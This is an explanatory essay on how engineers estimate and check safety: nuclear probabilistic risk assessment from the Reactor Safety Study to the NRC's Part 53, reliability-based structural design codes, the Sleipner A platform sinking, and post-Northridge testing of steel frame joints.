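Few licensing decisions had to be reopened. Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer, circulated a staff survey that had found only three uses of the study in need of reconsideration. In one, the staff had used the core-melt total as a benchmark when proposing a safety target for failures to shut down. The survey also recorded a complaint that reliance on the study had contributed to faulty decisions. Such influence was harder to trace, because a low estimate can discourage people from pursuing a problem without ever appearing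 in a licensing document.

In *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's blog, the former official Tom Murley recalls that the withdrawal also "had a chilling effect on the staff".

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after the withdrawal, a small leak and operator errors led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had identified both kinds of failure as major contributors to the risk. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more use of PRA, and the method regained credibility.

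The team had not predicted the Three Mile Island accident itself. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history (Bartel, 2016), the team's trees for Surry included no sequence in which operators turned off pumps they needed because they had misread an instrument. Three Mile Island's reactor also came from a different manufacturer than Surry's. The team had been too pessimistic about molten fuel, which it expected to eventually eat through the concrete floor. At Three Mile Island, the fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel.

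The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers but, taken alone, was a reason to doubt its estimate of the total core-melt rate. American power reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. If it was 1 in 2,000, the chance was about 18%, or some nine times higher.

Probabilistic risk assessment recovered because it had directed engineers' attention to small leaks. Regulators had concentrated on the largest pipe break because they assumed that a plant able to survive it could also survive smaller leaks. But during a small leak, the reactor stays at high pressure and needs different pumps, and the operators have more time to make mistakes.

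### Acceptance in steps

In 1988 the NRC required every plant owner to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. All chose to use a PRA. The agency's own study of five plants, published in 1990, used fifteen more years of data and found the plants somewhat safer than Rasmussen's team had estimated.

The strongest practical argument for probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) was that they found faults. The NRC reported in 1984 that almost every PRA of a particular plant had revealed problems in its design or operation. An owner can fix such a problem even if the calculated total risk is wrong.

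The total risk estimates varied suspiciously, even between plants with the same design. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000), a critique for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared Callaway in Missouri with Wolf Creek in Kansas, which was built from the same blueprints. Callaway's owner calculated that the most likely cause of core damage was flooding in Room 3101, which was full of electrical equipment at both plants. Wolf Creek's owner calculated that flooding there was ten times less likely to damage the core. Estimates for two Tennessee plants with the same design and the same owner differed at first by a factor of 13, and by a factor of two after some recalculation. Owners also defined core damage differently.

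Lochbaum also objected that the studies assumed a plant's design was sound, although owners had reported 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994. An NRC research director explained that a design error is either present or absent, so analysts could not treat it as a random event. That is a poor reason for leaving design errors out, because uncertainty about whether an error exists can also be expressed as a probability, although it is difficult to find a defensible number.

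Human error was another weak point. It accounted for 5 to 8% of the risk in the plant studies, but researchers at a government laboratory in Idaho examined 20 real incidents and put its average contribution above 90%. These incidents may not be typical, but such a large gap is hard to explain by selection alone.

The NRC nevertheless extended the use of PRA. Its 1995 policy statement called for wider use of PRA in all regulatory matters "to the extent supported by the state of the art". PRA was meant to complement the older rules based on prescribed accidents and to support defence in depth.

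Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, turned this policy into a procedure for owners who want to change an approved plant, for instance by testing a pump less often. The owner calculates how much the change would raise the core damage frequency. The guide then sets these limits:

| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | NRC's normal response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the request, usually without needing the plant's total |
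| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits are ten times stricter for the frequency of a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 3 in 100,000, and its owner wants more time to repair an emergency generator while the reactor runs. If the extra time raises the frequency by 2 in a million, the request falls in the middle row, and the total is low enough for the NRC to consider it.

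A request that meets the limits can still fail, because the owner must also comply with the regulations or obtain an exemption, preserve defence in depth, keep adequate safety margins and monitor the effects of the change. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed" to distinguish it from one based on risk numbers alone. One reason for not relying on the numbers alone, according to a passage in the guide that Lochbaum quotes, is that the contribution of accidents nobody has analysed is "difficult (if not impossible)" to estimate.

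Lochbaum had complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no standard for judging the quality of a PRA. The agency published separate guidance on this in 2004, and *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, also from the NRC, refers to it. The guidance endorses a standard from two engineering societies for calculating the risk of both core damage and large early releases. A common standard should reduce arbitrary differences between plants' assessments, but analysts who follow it can still all leave out the same accident.

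### Predicted and observed core damage

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five large ones have suffered core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate that Rasmussen's team had estimated for American plants.

The three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent, however, because an earthquake cut the plant's outside power and a tsunami then disabled its emergency power. Counting Fukushima once leaves three accidents, or one per 6,700 reactor-years. At the 1975 rate, one accident would be expected by now, and three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The 95% range for the true rate runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 reactor-years. The record therefore suggests that the 1975 estimate was too low, but does not rule it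 out.

People who want to know the danger of a typical reactor have good reason to count all five melts, since each contaminated a site and destroyed a plant. They can also add earlier accidents that melted some fuel, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, which raises the rate further. Defenders of PRA reply that Chernobyl had a Soviet design unlike any that Rasmussen's team studied, and that owners have improved their plants after each accident. Both points are fair, but almost any accident will reveal something unusual about the plant, so excluding reactors after they have melted will always make the record look better.

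Bartel records that in 2015 Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review, thought the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". Fukushima partly supports him. The team had identified the loss of all alternating current as an important route to a core melt, which is what happened there. But the cause was a natural disaster, and the team had concluded that such disasters contributed little to the risk. The Lewis review had refused to accept that conclusion for earthquakes.

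The record is even less useful for checking newer claims. If a modern design has a calculated core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 400 such reactors would have to run for 750 years without core damage to confirm it by the 3/n rule. Past accidents can show that the calculations for older plants were optimistic, but the claim that a new plant has a lower frequency still has to rest on the analysis.

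### Part 53

PRA has its largest formal role yet in Part 53, the optional licensing framework that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Another law firm's analysis, K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), describes PRA as largely complementary under the older rules and central under the new ones, where it affects equipment classification and the planning of emergency measures and security.

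The framework keeps a fixed dose limit for the accidents used to set the design. A person at the edge of the site must not receive more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) of radiation in any two hours after the release begins. For other accidents, section 53.220 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires applicants to show that "comprehensive risk metrics" meet objectives acceptable to the NRC, but it sets no numerical values. Applicants propose the measures and objectives, much as drug developers propose the ratings for their own models, and the NRC decides whether they provide enough safety.

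Under section 53.450(a), the applicant must perform a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two. The framework's list of definitions does not include "other systematic risk evaluations". This flexibility could be useful for a small, simple reactor, or for a new type whose parts have little failure history. Lewis and colleagues had recommended that analysts with poor data map the possible accidents and state the limits of their knowledge, without trying to quantify every uncertainty. But an applicant could also choose a less demanding analysis to avoid what a full PRA would reveal, so the effect of this flexibility depends heavily on what NRC reviewers accept.

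Section 53.450(b) requires applicants to use the analysis throughout the design. The analysis helps them choose which accidents to study, decide which equipment needs special treatment and set rules for keeping that equipment available. Section 53.450(c) requires the owner to update the analysis at least every five years until the plant closes permanently, so that it reflects modifications, new procedures and the plant's actual performance. The update requirement addresses another of Lochbaum's complaints, that the studies from the early 1990s had become outdated.

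Section 53.250 requires defence in depth to compensate for uncertainty in modelling and in the performance of barriers, equipment, staff and management programmes. For accidents outside the fixed test, the ban on relying on a single protection covers engineered features, human actions and programmes.

This arrangement is partly circular, because under section 53.450(b) applicants must also use the risk analysis to judge whether their defence in depth is adequate. If they have overlooked a common cause of failure, they may overrate both the plant's safety and the protections meant to cover such mistakes. The ban limits the effect of such an error, since it applies whatever the calculated risk. But it does not ensure that the protections are independent, so reviewers have to look for shared causes of failure themselves rather than just count the layers of protection.

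## Calculated reliability in structural design codes

Reactor owners commission a risk assessment for each plant, but engineers almost never calculate the failure probability of an individual office block. Code committees calculate it in advance for typical beams, columns and walls, and use the results to set multipliers for loads and strengths. Engineers apply these multipliers with ordinary arithmetic. Their calculations are usually the main evidence of a structure's strength, because engineers rarely load a finished building or bridge to its design limit.

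### From proof loads to calculation

Most buildings and bridges are one of a kind, so engineers cannot test one to failure and put an identical one into service. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, attributes civil engineers' heavy reliance on analysis to the scale and uniqueness of structures. Ordinary use does not test a structure's limit either. American rules multiply roughly the heaviest floor load expected in fifty years by 1.6, so a floor can serve for generations without coming near its design limit.

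Engineers once relied more on proof loading, in which they put a heavy load on a finished structure to show that it can carry the weight. The US Transportation Research Board's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* traces such tests in Switzerland back to at least 1891. Several bridges in Serbia, Switzerland and France collapsed during load tests. Switzerland and Italy still require them before some new bridges open, but the test load normally stays below the design limit because reaching it could damage a sound bridge.

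As theory improved, engineers moved most of the testing from the finished structure to its materials and parts. They crushed samples of concrete, pulled steel bars apart and bent beams until they failed, then calculated how the whole structure would behave. Until the 1960s, codes covered the remaining uncertainty with a single safety factor. An engineer might keep the calculated stress below 60% of the stress at which steel yields, which gave a safety factor of 5/3. Committees chose these factors by judgement, and nobody knew what risk of failure they implied.

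Structures with the same safety factor can have very different risks of failure. Suppose a tower's weight puts its wall under 400 pounds per square inch (psi) of compression, while the wind adds 500 psi of tension on one side. The net tension is 100 psi, so if the wall cracks at 200 psi, it seems to have a safety factor of two. But a wind load only 20% higher would raise the wind's tension to 600 psi and the net tension to 200 psi, enough to crack the wall. Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues give this example in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (1980), a report for the National Bureau of Standards, and connect it with the collapse of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.

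### The reliability index

Committees can compare designs more consistently if they treat strength and load as uncertain quantities. Let R be the strength of a beam and Q the effect of the heaviest load it meets in fifty years, in the same units. The beam fails if R is less than Q. The **reliability index**, β, is the distance between average strength and average load, in standard deviations of their difference:

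β = (mean R − mean Q) / √(σR² + σQ²)

Here σR and σQ are the standard deviations of strength and load, which the formula assumes to be independent. Suppose that the average strength is 300 kilonewton-metres with a standard deviation of 30, and the average load effect is 180 with a standard deviation of 25. Then

β = (300 − 180) / √(30² + 25²) = 120 / 39.05 ≈ 3.07

If strength and load both follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the chance of failure is the area under the curve more than 3.07 standard deviations below the mean. That is 0.00106, or about 1 in 940.

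The index depends only on averages and standard deviations, but the failure probability also depends on the shape of the curves. For the heaviest floor loads, the 1980 report used a skewed curve with a longer upper tail. Using that curve for the load in the example, with the same averages and standard deviations, raises the failure probability to about 1 in 260. Engineers rarely have enough data to tell which curve is right, so *Annex D* of a model code by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) recommends standardising the choice.

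If engineers apply a proof load that produces a load effect of 240 to every such beam, about 1 in 44 will fail. Removing these weakest beams lowers the failure probability of the rest to about 1 in 4,700 under the normal curve. But only about 1 in 27 of the broken beams would have failed in service, so proof loading is a wasteful way to deal with ordinary variation in strength. It is much more useful against a serious design error, which this calculation ignores.

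### From an index to a design rule

A code committee can work backwards from a target index to a simple rule. The likeliest way for the beam to fail is for a fairly weak specimen to meet a fairly heavy load. The mathematics divides the 3.07 standard deviations between strength and load according to how much each varies:

strength: 300 − 3.07 × 30²/39.05 ≈ 229

load: 180 + 3.07 × 25²/39.05 ≈ 229

The critical strength is 0.76 times the average strength, and the critical load is 1.27 times the average load. The committee can therefore require that 0.76 times the average strength be at least 1.27 times the average load. With a target index of 3.5, the factors would be about 0.75 and 1.31, and the beam would need an average strength of 317.

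Actual codes use standard "nominal" values instead of averages. They also give each kind of load its own factor, because engineers can predict a building's weight much better than the snow or the crowds on it:

φ · Rn ≥ γ1 · Q1 + γ2 · Q2 + …

Rn is the calculated strength, φ is the resistance factor and each γ is a load factor.

Tests of members and materials supply the data on strength. For a common type of steel beam, the 1980 report found that measured strength averaged 1.02 times the prediction, a comparison that validates the strength formula over many specimens. The steel averaged 1.05 times its specified strength, and the dimensions were correct on average. Real beams were therefore about 1.07 times as strong as their nominal value, on average. The variations in these three factors, 6%, 10% and 5% respectively, combine to about 13%.

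### The calibration of 1980

The formulas do not show which index is high enough. Ellingwood and three colleagues, who worked together at the Bureau in the summer of 1979, took their answer largely from existing practice. They calculated the index for typical members designed under the codes of the time. The results ranged from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to over 7 for certain masonry walls, but many common members fell between 2.5 and 3. Engineers generally agreed that these designs were satisfactory, so the team chose targets close to them:

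| Loads considered together | Target index | Failure probability in 50 years, by the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the building, plus occupants or snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| The same with wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| The same with earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |

The team wanted designs under the new rules to be "essentially the same, in an overall sense" as before. It searched for the load factors that came closest to the targets across many combinations of load. The best fit for dead load (the weight of the building) was about 1.1, but the team doubted that the profession would accept a factor so low. For a floor, the engineer takes 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the live load (people and furniture). If the unfactored loads produce bending moments of 50 and 80 kilonewton-metres, the factored total is 188. Dividing this by a resistance factor of 0.78 shows that the beam needs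 a calculated strength of at least 241 kilonewton-metres.

The national load standard adopted the factors in 1982, and the floor rule is still in the current edition, ASCE 7-22. Matching past designs was a sensible start, because millions of standing buildings are better evidence than any committee's view of acceptable risk. This argument is weaker for earthquakes than for floor loads, because floors carry people and furniture every day, but few buildings have been through an earthquake as strong as the one they were designed for. A lack of collapses therefore does little to show that they would survive one. The team recognised that the wind and earthquake targets were low, and left the profession to decide whether to raise them or explain why they were adequate.

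European committees have been just as reluctant to depart from experience. Formichi (2025) explains in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’* that the central target in the Eurocodes, Europe's structural design standards, is a reliability index of 3.8 over fifty years, or a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000, and that national authorities can choose their own target. The usual factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones. An economic optimisation gave very different values, including 2.35 for snow and 1.94 for wind. The code's background report advised caution because the theory was open to question, the change could be expensive and the existing factors had no bad record.

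### Why the probabilities are notional

Taken literally, the American earthquake target would mean that 1 in 25 members designed exactly to the limit fail within fifty years. Ellingwood and his colleagues called such figures "notional" and considered them useful, at best, for comparing designs. The data are limited, and the calculation usually covers one member at a time. In a real building, a weak beam can pass part of its load to neighbouring members, and walls and cladding may help carry it.

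Even comparisons between reliability indices can produce absurd numbers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) calculated indices for members designed to the Eurocodes, using the factors each country had chosen. They ranged from 2.9 for a composite floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in Britain. Converted to probabilities with the normal distribution, these indices make the slab more than 300 million times as likely to fail as the wall. The wall may well be safer, but there is no evidence for a ratio of that size.

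Calibration also makes the calculated failure probability partly arbitrary. If a committee assumed more variation in loads and accepted a correspondingly higher failure probability, it could end up with the same buildings. JCSS acknowledges this but still considers the probabilities meaningful. It treats them as degrees of belief that should be right on average over many decisions, provided the judgements behind them are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic.

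Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, tried to check calculated failure probabilities against actual collapses. The probabilities in 21 publications ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10¹⁹ per year. With earthquakes and other extreme events excluded, the median was about 1 in 94,000 per year, while about 1 in 300,000 buildings worldwide collapsed each year. They concluded that the calculations are conservative on average. The evidence is weak because the publications were not a representative sample and a calculated "failure" may mean only that one member has exceeded its limit.

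### Human error

The most serious objection to these calculations is that the reliability index covers only random variation in loads and materials. According to *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability*, errors in planning, design, construction and use cause most structural failures. The current Eurocode, EN 1990-1:2023, states that it makes no allowance for gross human error.

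The usual reply is that checking and inspection, rather than factors, should deal with mistakes. For example, suppose that 1 design in 1,000 contains an error bad enough to cause a collapse. At an index of 3.8, random variation adds only 0.07 collapses per 1,000 structures, so a higher index would barely reduce the total of 1.07. A check that finds nine errors in ten would reduce it to 0.17.

Inspection affects ordinary variation too. In the 1980 calculations, a typical brick wall had a reliability index of 7.4 if the workmanship was inspected and 4.7 if it was not. The Eurocode assumes qualified designers and adequate supervision. Its Annex B sets out levels of design checking and site inspection, but the annex is only guidance, and its use depends on each country's law. Proske and Schmid warn that where a lack of training or supervision causes many collapses, a safety concept that leaves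 out human error has limited value.

A second check, like a reactor's duplicate safety pump, adds less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. For example, two checkers who start from the same computer output may miss the same error.

### Where codes still use tests

Europe is now replacing its first generation of Eurocodes, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) will withdraw on 30 March 2028, according to BSI's *Eurocode* (2023). The new edition keeps an annex on "design assisted by testing", which engineers can use to derive a design value from tests instead of a standard formula, for example for an unusual joint or a new product.

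An engineer who tests only a few specimens must allow for the small sample when estimating the strength that 95% of all such members should exceed. If the engineer has no other information about the variation, the usual formula subtracts 3.37 standard deviations from the average of three specimens, 1.92 from the average of ten and 1.64 from the average of a very large number. With an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 30, the usable strength is 199 for three specimens, 242 for ten and 251 for a very large number. Testing ten specimens instead of three would therefore let the engineer count on over 20% more strength from the same design.

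Engineers now use load tests mainly on existing bridges, when drawings are missing, the concrete has deteriorated or a calculation gives a doubtful result. In a diagnostic test, they apply ordinary traffic loads and use the measurements to correct the model. In a proof test, they increase the load in steps towards a target and stop if the measurements suggest lasting damage. A bridge that reaches the target could carry that load on the day of the test, but corrosion can still weaken it afterwards. A new part of the Eurocode, EN 1990-2, covers the assessment of existing structures, and JRC's *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025) lists a formal vote on it for October and November 2025.

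### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger. The base had four tall shafts and 24 hollow cells, each 12 metres across. Where three cells met, their walls enclosed a triangular space called a tricell. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with seawater once their tops went under, and their walls had to keep that water out of the cells. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base to prepare for fitting the deck when water rushed in. Within minutes the base was sinking to the bottom, more than 200 metres down. Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991) put the base's cost at $194 million, and later estimates of the total economic loss reached about $700 million.

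The designers had used finite-element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. They approximated the tricell poorly, so the analysis underestimated the shear force, which tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next. The usual figure for the underestimate is 47%, from an excerpt of a report by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF. If the calculated shear was 47% below the true value, the true value was about 1.9 times the calculated one, which is more than the traditional steel factor of 5/3 would cover. An error of this size would raise the failure probability of the beam in the earlier example from 1 in 940 to about 3 in 4.

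The second error was in the reinforcement. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the loss to both the inaccurate analysis and an unfortunate arrangement of the steel. The failed wall had no stirrups, the bars that resist shear, because the analysis had made them seem unnecessary. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if either the stirrups had continued higher up the wall or certain other bars had been half a metre longer.

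A hand calculation could have exposed the analytical error. Suppose the water pushes on a strip of wall one metre high and 4 metres wide with a net pressure of 650 kilopascals, roughly the pressure 65 metres down. The total force is 2,600 kilonewtons, and by symmetry each end of the strip must carry 1,300 kilonewtons, whatever the details of the concrete. A computer result 47% too low would give 689 kilonewtons at each end and leave nearly half of the total force without support. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise from an engineering simulation association, also makes the point that an engineer can often predict such a force without the computer.

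The designers could also have repeated the analysis with smaller pieces. A substantial change in the shear would have shown that the first answer was unreliable. American regulators had required a similar check of reactor cooling codes since 1973. An independent analyst with a separate model would probably have found the error too, but only checking the reinforcement against the original forces would not have revealed it.

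Testing the wall beforehand would have helped only if the test reproduced the water pressure correctly, because loading a specimen to the calculated shear would have repeated the designers' mistake. After the sinking, Norwegian Contractors had eight full-scale test sections checked, and Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the work confirmed the cause. Lowering the base had itself acted as a proof load. It destroyed the base but revealed the error before anyone put a 57,000-ton deck with accommodation for about 200 people on top.

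*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* recommended more teaching of basic structural mechanics and closer coordination between preliminary designs and computer analyses. Design codes have been slower to address computer analysis. According to BSI, an amendment to EN 1990 introduces rules for design with numerical methods, including a framework for verification and validation.

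## Earthquake design by simulation, and the return of testing

A building may stand for decades before a strong earthquake tests it. On 17 January 1994, the Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles cracked the joints of many welded steel frames that engineers had considered especially safe. Code committees then demanded full-size tests of the joints. Over the next two decades, engineers also came to rely on simulation to justify tall buildings that depart from the ordinary rules.

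### The tests behind the welded connection

A steel moment frame resists sideways movement through stiff joints between its beams and columns. In a severe earthquake, the beams should absorb energy by bending permanently near their ends, which works only if the joints do not break first.

A typical beam has two horizontal plates, called flanges, joined by a vertical web. From the early 1970s, engineers in the western United States usually welded the flanges to the column and bolted the web to a small plate. Hamburger recalls in *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames* that the 1988 building code required this detail in earthquake-resisting steel frames unless the engineer proved that another would work. The alternative also had to withstand 25% more force.

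The evidence came from direct tests, many of them by Egor Popov's group at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers attached a beam to a short column, pushed the beam's free end back and forth, and measured the plastic rotation, which is the angle of permanent bending at the joint. Engineers then considered 0.02 radians, or a little over one degree, adequate. After the earthquake, Reis and Bonowitz, in *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, went back through the published results:

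| Year and number of specimens | Beam depth | Result | Researchers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969, 24 | 8 inches | Most bent well, but some welds broke | Very reliable |
| 1972, 8 | 18 and 24 inches | All reached 0.02, but four of five with bolted webs then broke abruptly | Excellent ductility |
| 1985, 8 | 18 inches | Two bent without breaking abruptly | Design criteria verified |
| 1988, 18 | 18 and 21 inches | Four of the eight typical joints exceeded 0.01 | Weld quality is important |
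| 1993, 8 | 21 and 24 inches | One reached 0.015 | Performance too variable |

The researchers usually blamed broken welds on poor workmanship, which they expected inspectors to catch on a real site. Michael Engelhardt and a colleague, who ran the 1993 tests, suspected instead that inspectors were missing flaws in ordinary welds. A welding expert called their assumption "very much out of line". The pair published their full results one month before the earthquake. Popov later regretted that he had not been "sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were".

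### Larger beams than anyone had tested

None of these programmes tested a beam deeper than 24 inches (61 cm) or heavier than 76 pounds per foot. This hardly mattered at first. Roeder notes in *State of the Art Report on Connection Performance* that many 20- and 30-storey buildings of the 1960s and early 1970s had beams 21 to 27 inches deep, because nearly every joint was rigid and shared the load. Engineers later saved money by using rigid joints in only a few frames, which then needed much larger members. Even two- and three-storey buildings ended up with beams 36 or 40 inches deep. New design software helped engineers trim each frame to the minimum the code allowed, but it did not analyse the joints.

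After the earthquake, inspectors found fractures in beams weighing up to 300 pounds per foot, about four times the heaviest that anyone had tested. Elementary mechanics explains why deeper beams are more vulnerable. If the flange can stretch by a fraction ε before it fails, and the beam yields over a length L, a beam of depth d can rotate by about

θ = 2 · ε · L / d

If the flange can stretch by 2% and the beam yields over 12 inches of its length, a beam 18 inches deep can rotate by 0.027 radians, which meets the old standard of 0.02. A beam 36 inches deep can rotate by only 0.013 radians, which falls short of the standard. Popov and a colleague had urged caution in 1969 about applying their results to other beam sizes.

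Experience seemed to support the connection too. Moderate earthquakes shook Californian steel buildings several times in the 1970s and 1980s, and cursory inspections found little damage. But fireproofing and ceilings hid the joints, so those inspections could not detect damage there. When engineers later inspected about thirty buildings shaken by the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, they found damaged connections in five. One six-storey building had 107 damaged connections, which nobody discovered until 1996.

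### What the inspectors found after Northridge

Workers at the Getty museum, then under construction, noticed cracks in the exposed joints. At Santa Clarita City Hall, a broken bolt fell on an engineer's head when he opened a ceiling. No steel frame collapsed, but in a few buildings more than half the connections had fractured.

Early counts exaggerated the damage. Inspectors had recorded flaws from the original welding as earthquake damage, and some people apparently mistook a list of buildings awaiting inspection for a list of damaged ones. Reis and Bonowitz consider about 100 damaged buildings a realistic figure, although some reports claimed 200. By May 1998, the city had records of about 230 inspections, 90 of which had found no damage.

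Beam depth mattered in real buildings, as it had in the laboratory. Roeder reports that none of the inspected frames with beams shallower than 21 inches had cracks in the beams or columns themselves, compared with about 18.5% of those with beams at least 30 inches deep. Newer buildings also cracked more often, but they differed from older ones in several ways, including beam depth, the number of rigid joints and the strength of the steel, and the effects of these differences cannot be separated in the survey data.

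The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for most of a $12 million research programme run by a partnership called SAC. According to the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2014), the five-year programme included hundreds of laboratory tests and thousands of analyses of frames. It found several causes: the shape of the joint concentrated stress at the welds, many welders and inspectors had done poor work, and the usual weld metal had no guaranteed resistance to cracking.

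Tougher weld metal helped but did not solve the problem. In one series of tests, two joints with 24-inch beams and the old weld metal broke without any plastic rotation, while two similar joints with tougher metal reached 0.016 and 0.017 radians. Eight joints with tough weld metal and beams 30 or 36 inches deep reached only 0.006 to 0.018 radians, so even the best fell short of the old standard. So engineers also changed the joint's shape. In one popular design, the reduced beam section, they trim the beam's flanges a short distance from the column so that the beam bends there and the weld carries less stress.

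### Full-size tests become the rule

In September 1994 the organisation behind the main western building code removed the standard connection in an emergency change. Designers then had to support each connection with cyclic tests, in which a machine bends a specimen back and forth.

The current criterion is in AISC's *Seismic Provisions for Structural Steel Buildings* (2022). For the most demanding class of frame, the joint must withstand a storey drift angle of 0.04 radians, which is equivalent to the top of a 4-metre storey moving 16 centimetres sideways relative to the bottom. At that angle the joint must normally still resist at least 80% of the bending moment at which the beam's whole cross-section yields. The machine first applies 28 smaller cycles, starting at 0.00375 radians, and the specimen must then survive at least one full cycle at 0.04.

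The standard also limits extrapolation. The test beam must be at least 90% as deep as the beam in the building and at least 75% as heavy per foot. A test of a 24-inch beam weighing 76 pounds per foot can therefore justify beams up to about 27 inches deep and 101 pounds per foot. The tests before 1994 could not have justified a 36-inch beam under these limits. An engineer who wants to exceed them needs a qualified peer review and the building official's approval.

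At least two specimens must pass, which is weak statistical evidence. A joint that failed three times in four would still pass both tests about 6% of the time. Confidence in the design has to come mostly from understanding how the joint bends and controlling how it is built. The standard therefore requires the specimen to match the building in details such as welding position, weld backing and inspection methods. The weld metal may differ only within limits on its measured strength and toughness.

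Engineers can avoid new tests by choosing a "prequalified" connection, one that an AISC panel has already reviewed. Engelhardt, who later chaired the panel, and its secretary wrote in Modern Steel Construction (2016) that no connection could become prequalified without large-scale testing. By then, nine connections were prequalified, each with limits on beam and column size. These limits can change as evidence accumulates. For example, AISC (2022) allows larger beams with the reduced beam section connection than before.

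Simulation helped the Strong-Frame connection gain acceptance. The connection is deliberately too weak to meet the 80% requirement because it protects the beam by letting small steel links yield instead. The panel asked for two further studies comparing frames that used it with conventional frames. In simulations with a set of strong ground motions, the two kinds of frame performed essentially the same, and the panel accepted the connection for beams up to about 16 inches deep. The simulations extended the laboratory evidence to whole frames, but the joint itself had still gone through cyclic tests.

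### Designing a tower by simulation

Engineers must calculate how a whole tower would behave in an earthquake. Prescriptive codes simplify the task with standard forces, approved structural systems and height limits. In performance-based design, an engineer may depart from some of these rules by showing that the building would perform adequately. For example, a developer might want a tower braced only by a concrete core at a height where the prescriptive code would also require a moment frame.

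The national load standard, ASCE 7, sets out a procedure for such simulations. The engineer starts with the maximum considered earthquake, shaking so severe that many sites would experience it only about once in 2,500 years. A specialist selects at least eleven ground motions, mostly recordings of past earthquakes, and scales them to represent that level of shaking at the site.

The engineer then applies each motion to a computer model. For a building simplified to a single mass m, the equation is

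m · d²u/dt² + c · du/dt + F = −m · ag

Here u is the building's sideways movement relative to the ground, ag is the ground's acceleration, c represents damping, the gradual loss of energy, and F is the structure's resistance. In a linear analysis, F is proportional to u. A nonlinear analysis also accounts for damage, so F depends on the structure's past movement as well. A cracked wall or a bent beam, for example, is less stiff the next time the building sways. Modellers fit this behaviour to cyclic tests of components, then calculate the whole building's movement in small time steps.

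To pass, a design must keep the average drift in each storey across the eleven motions within twice the ordinary code limit, which for a typical tower means 4% of the storey's height. The engineer also checks individual parts and is stricter with those that would fail suddenly. For an ordinary building, at most one of the eleven motions may produce an unacceptable result, such as a simulated collapse.

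Eleven motions are a small sample. If a quarter of all suitable motions would produce an unacceptable result, the building would still have about a 20% chance of passing that part of the check. The drift limits and the checks on individual parts make a wrong approval less likely.

ASCE 7 requires an independent review of both the design criteria and the results by people acceptable to the building official. The reviewers need to understand ground motions, structural behaviour and nonlinear modelling. Most building departments do not have this expertise.

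### The 10% collapse limit

FEMA published the P-695 procedure in 2009 to help code committees judge new types of structure by estimating their probability of collapse. Analysts design a set of representative buildings under the proposed rules, then model each one using data from component tests. They subject each model to 44 recorded ground motions and increase the strength of the shaking until half of the motions cause collapse. They divide that strength by the strength of the maximum considered earthquake to get the collapse margin, which they adjust for the characteristics of rare earthquakes.

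The probability of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake is then

P = Φ(−ln M / β)

Φ is the area under the normal curve below the value in brackets, and β is the total uncertainty (here it does not mean the reliability index). The procedure assigns 0.4 to the differences between earthquakes and adds an allowance for each of three other sources: the design rules, the test data and the model. A reviewer might rate all three "good", which gives each an allowance of 0.2:

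β = √(0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.53

With a margin of 2, the collapse probability is about 9.5%. If the three ratings are only "fair", each allowance rises to 0.35, β becomes 0.73 and the probability is 17%. The average probability for each group of similar buildings must not exceed 10%, and no individual building's may exceed 20%. A design with weaker evidence therefore needs a larger margin, about 2.5 instead of 2. Requiring a larger margin is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, although the ratings are expert judgements and cannot reveal a kind of failure that the model leaves out.

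The 10% limit is on the chance of collapse if the maximum considered earthquake happens. The overall target in ASCE 7 is much lower, about a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years at most sites, and the limits are stricter for essential buildings such as hospitals.

### Forecasting a shake-table test

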